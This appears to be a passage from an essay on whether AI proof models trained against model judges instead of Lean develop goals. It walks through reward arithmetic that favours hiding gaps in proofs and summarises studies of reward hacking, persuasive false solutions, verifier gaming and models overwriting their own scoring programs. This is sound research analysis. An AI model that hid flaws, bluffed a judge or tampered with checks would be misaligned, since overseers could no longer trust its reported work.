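Goal-directed cognition needs some estimate of whether a step brings the result closer. When Lean checks the proofs, part of that estimate comes from outside the model. In DeepSeek's system, one network both writes and judges the proofs. In each training cycle, DeepSeek first trained the network as a judge, then started the proof writer from the judge's saved weights. The writer's instructions tell it to keep fixing problems until it "can make no further progress". Shao and colleagues say they wanted to make the model "explicitly aware of its reward function", so that it could pursue the reward by reasoning rather than blind trial and error. This comes close to a definition of goal-directed cognition, since the model has a description of the result, compares its draft with that description and changes the draft.

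Removing Lean adds to the judging a model must do, but systems that used Lean already had to do some of it. AlphaProof needed a neural network to estimate which partial proofs were promising, and that estimate is closer to planning than a validity check is. A reasoning model that submits its work to Lean also has to judge which ideas are worth writing up.

In the open systems, judging is also more separate from writing than "the model judges itself" suggests. During a contest-scale run, the judge receives a problem and a proof in a separate request, with no indication of who wrote the proof, and an ordinary program compares the scores. Mahdavi and colleagues suspected that training had mostly made their judge stricter about missing justifications. Such a judge evaluates proofs without having a goal that they succeed, much as a spelling checker evaluates spelling. The case for a new component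 of goal-directed cognition is strongest within a single chain of thought, where the model's verdict on a draft can directly change what it writes next.

### What training rewards

If a model judge replaces Lean as the source of reward, training rewards a proof with a gap whenever the judge misses the gap, whereas Lean would have rejected the proof.

If a proof needs a lemma that the model can't prove, the model can leave the gap visible or hide it by claiming that the lemma is easy. DeepSeek's reward weights the proof at 0.76 and an accurate self-assessment at 0.24. The table applies that formula to three responses, assuming that the judge scores every proof 0 or 1 and finds no fault with the wording of the self-assessment.

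| What the model writes | Reward if the judge notices the gap | Reward if it misses the gap | Average if it misses 10% of such gaps | Average if it misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible gap, gives itself 0 | 0.24 | Cannot miss it | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Hidden gap, gives itself 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Hidden gap, gives itself 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Claiming full marks for a bad proof maximizes the expected reward only if the judge misses more than half of the gaps in such proofs, so the reward discourages false claims. But if the judge misses any gaps, hiding one gets a higher average reward than showing it. The judge scores the proof without seeing the self-assessment, so a model can write a misleading proof, report the flaw in its self-assessment, and still get more reward on average than if the proof had shown the flaw. Under Nvidia's version of the reward, which drops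 the self-assessment, a proof with a visible gap gets no reward, while one with a hidden gap gets some whenever the judge misses it. Training strengthens whichever attempts scored well, so a model can learn to hide gaps without any intention to deceive.

Whether a model drifts in this direction depends on how often it happens to hide gaps and how often the judge accepts them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simpler version of this with small models and short-answer mathematics. In the models' earlier training, they planted empty responses that some judges mark as correct, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", and then trained the models against those judges. They could predict which trick would spread first by multiplying how often the model produced each one by how often the judge accepted it. Tricks spread only on hard problems, where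 an accepted trick was often the only success among the attempts that training compared, so training reinforced it strongly. None spread in the control runs without planted responses.

These tricks are much cruder than a hidden gap in a proof, but the point about difficulty probably applies to proofs too, since a bluff gains most when honest attempts nearly always fail. Moshkov and colleagues trained Nvidia's proof writer on problems that the starting model had solved in one to three of four attempts. This excluded problems the model had failed every time, where a bluff would have had no honest successes to compete with, though Nvidia may have had other reasons for the choice.

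Studies of proofs have found parts of this mechanism, but they haven't shown it operating in a model trained for olympiads. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested model judges on university-level proofs and found that they gave credit for authoritative formatting and a plausible set-up even when the logic had fatal flaws. GPT-5.2 Pro gave a quarter of the marks to a coherent proof that answered a different question. *QEDBENCH* warns that training against such judges would favour persuasive "hallucinated rigor", but it didn't test models trained that way.

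*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes training a "sneaky" model, rewarded for writing convincing false solutions to school mathematics problems, alongside a judge that learned to catch them. The sneaky model succeeded, but it needed more training steps in the second round, after the judge had improved. So a model can learn persuasive error when training rewards it directly, and a judge can become harder to fool by training against such a model.

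Ordinary proof training has produced more reassuring results. *QED-Nano* describes a small model trained with rewards from a model grader. A reading of some of the model's proofs found "no clear evidence" of attempts to game the grader. At Nvidia, the training reward rose together with scores from GPT-5.5, a separate evaluator. If the model had mainly learned to fool its own judge, GPT-5.5's scores should have lagged behind. This check can't detect errors that every model judge misses, though, and at the 2026 IMO, Nvidia's judges and the outside jury made the same overestimate on problems 3 and 6.

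Judges may also get worse as the models they judge improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the checkers used in training. In one study, a judge working without a reference solution caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That study measured the judge outside training, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning. Random checker errors mostly slow learning down, and they conclude that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find it and trigger it again.

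A formal verifier reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) claims that only formally grounded checkers, such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of a game, stay reliable when a generator is trained against them, and that human raters and model judges fail under enough training pressure. Yet *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that exploit the unstated assumptions of an automatic checker. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a logic benchmark where models were supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they labeled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels without finding a rule.

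Lean can also accept a proof that doesn't solve the intended problem, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may not match that problem. A person can guard against this by reading one statement per problem. A model judge, however, might miss an error in any line of any proof.

A model that drifted towards proofs with hidden gaps would have been shaped by approval, but that wouldn't make approval its goal. Drexler's point that a trained system needn't represent its reward still applies, though less well to DeepSeek's model, because its instructions spell out the marking rules and warn that someone will catch cheating. But the rules describe a good proof, so a model that followed them closely would write better proofs. A chain of thought that considered what this particular judge tends to overlook would be more worrying.

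### Which tasks the method can reach

OpenAI chose prose proofs partly so that the method would not depend on mathematics. Wei told Sequoia Capital that informal mathematics was a "kernel of difficulty" for a very broad set of hard-to-verify tasks that need long thinking. Hsu hoped the techniques for such tasks would improve ChatGPT and the company's agent, and Brown said OpenAI had already used them in other systems or planned to. Tworek said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT agent. A method that rewards only what Lean accepts can't train a model to write essays or plan research, whereas a model judge can score almost any text.

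Olympiad gold without a formal verifier counts in favour of Yudkowsky's concern, because needing one would have helped keep a theorem prover narrow.

How well the method works elsewhere is less clear. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. A model judge compared each answer with a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked the judge's decisions. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the judge credited something the answer never stated, much as a judge of proofs might fill in a missing step.

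Even after training with the stronger judge, the model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise than before, and judges using no list of criteria preferred the untrained model's answers. Olympiad mathematics largely avoids this problem because mathematicians agree on what counts as a complete proof. The standard becomes harder to write down as the method moves away from mathematics, and a better judge doesn't fix that.

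Tworek's remark is also weaker evidence than it first seems, because OpenAI trained its agent to take actions too, and using the same training system doesn't show that the skills are shared.

Agents can also learn without a model judge, because the results of many actions can be checked directly, such as whether a program runs or an order goes through. Drexler's 2019 example of a dangerous system had the objective of moving money into certain accounts, which a bank balance can measure exactly. Removing the formal verifier therefore matters most for tasks whose results are hard to measure, but objectives that are easy to measure can also be dangerous.

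People also still choose the tasks. The 2025 systems worked on problems from the IMO, and Brown named inventing interesting problems as the next hurdle for the models.

### How the system decides to stop

A search that uses Lean can stop when Lean accepts a proof or the budget runs out, without any judgement by the model. A system that writes proofs in prose needs a judgement about whether its proof is finished, and sometimes about whether to keep trying. The best-known example of such a judgement is OpenAI's "no answer" on problem 6.

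The model may have assessed its prospects and given up, as its comments on its own progress suggest. Or OpenAI may have trained it to output "no answer" when its work looked a certain way. A developer can make such an output available through instructions, as DeepSeek does by telling its model that it is "totally ok" to present problems it couldn't fix, and that the worst response is a wrong solution with a false claim that it is correct.

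The two readings overlap, because rewarding accurate self-assessment trains the model to estimate its proof's chance of passing. Under DeepSeek's formula and the table's assumptions, a model that has finished a proof does best to give itself full marks if the judge is more likely than not to pass it. A model trained this way needs some internal signal that tracks its chances, but that signal tracks the judge's verdict, which usually but not always matches whether the proof is correct.

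The readings predict different behavior when the scoring changes. A model that weighs its prospects should submit its best attempt when partial credit is available and abstain when wrong answers lose points. The IMO awards partial credit, so abstaining there looks more like a trained habit than a calculation about points, unless the model had no information about the scoring or a separate program made the decision.

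The model's "no answer" on problem 6 is mild evidence against a persistent goal of solving it, since a system with that goal would have had no reason to give up while time remained. However, the session may have run out of time. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's next step was reasoning sessions lasting several days. Brown pointed out that testing a model that thinks for a month takes a month, so people will see fewer complete runs as sessions get longer, and the model's own decisions about when to give up will matter more.

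### Preferring a page or preferring the world

A proof is correct or incorrect whether or not anybody reads it. A model that chooses steps because they complete a proof has a goal in a modest sense, but writing the correct text fully achieves that goal. A judge's approval is a state of the world outside the text, although a very small one. Only one of the four differences, the change in what training rewards, gives a model any reason to pursue something beyond the text.

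A model could make its proof more persuasive without making it more correct by adding a sentence saying that an expert had confirmed it. Some judges do accept a bare claim that an answer is correct. This behaviour alone wouldn't be much evidence that the model has a preference about the world, because a model can pick up a persuasive habit without representing the judge at all. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, two rates measured before training were enough to predict which trick would spread first, which left little for foresight to explain. Better evidence would be a model that met an unfamiliar judge and worked out a new way to persuade it.

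In this debate, "goals" refers to at least three properties: planning within a task, aims that persist across tasks, and willingness to use methods outside the task, such as altering the checker. The table shows how removing the formal verifier could affect each.

| Change | Planning within a task | Aims that persist across tasks | Acting outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does more of the judging | Strengthens the case | No direct effect | No direct effect |
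| Training rewards a judge's approval | The plan may aim at looking correct | Possible if a taste for approval becomes an aim | Creates a reason to influence the judge |
| The method reaches more tasks | No direct effect | Longer projects may train it | The same method can train models that use tools |
| The model decides when to stop | Requires an estimate of success | Giving up is mild evidence against it | No direct effect |

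The olympiad results are mainly evidence about planning within a task. They make it more likely that the models plan in this way, but do not show how much of the planning took place inside the models.

The contests barely tested whether models have lasting aims. A student has to decide whether to abandon problem 2 to save time for problem 3. In Nvidia's 2026 run, the searches for each day's three problems ran independently and at the same time, and a program decided when each one ended, so no model had to give up anything on one problem for the sake of another. A model with a habit of hiding gaps would do so in proof after proof, but it would be repeating the same response rather than pursuing a single aim through all of them.

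The 2025 contest did not test whether models would act outside the task, because neither gold-level model had tools. Gupta and Joshi review coding experiments in which models could overwrite the program that scored them. In one study, the models' early attempts to tamper failed and they backed off, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest rewards were scarce. One small model ended up tampering 99.9% of the time. In another study, only two of eight models learned to tamper without first training on examples of it. The checkers in both studies were ordinary programs, and the models could cheat because they had permission to change them. A system that used Lean and could edit its own checker would have the same opportunity, whereas a model that writes proofs in prose without tools can only change its proof.
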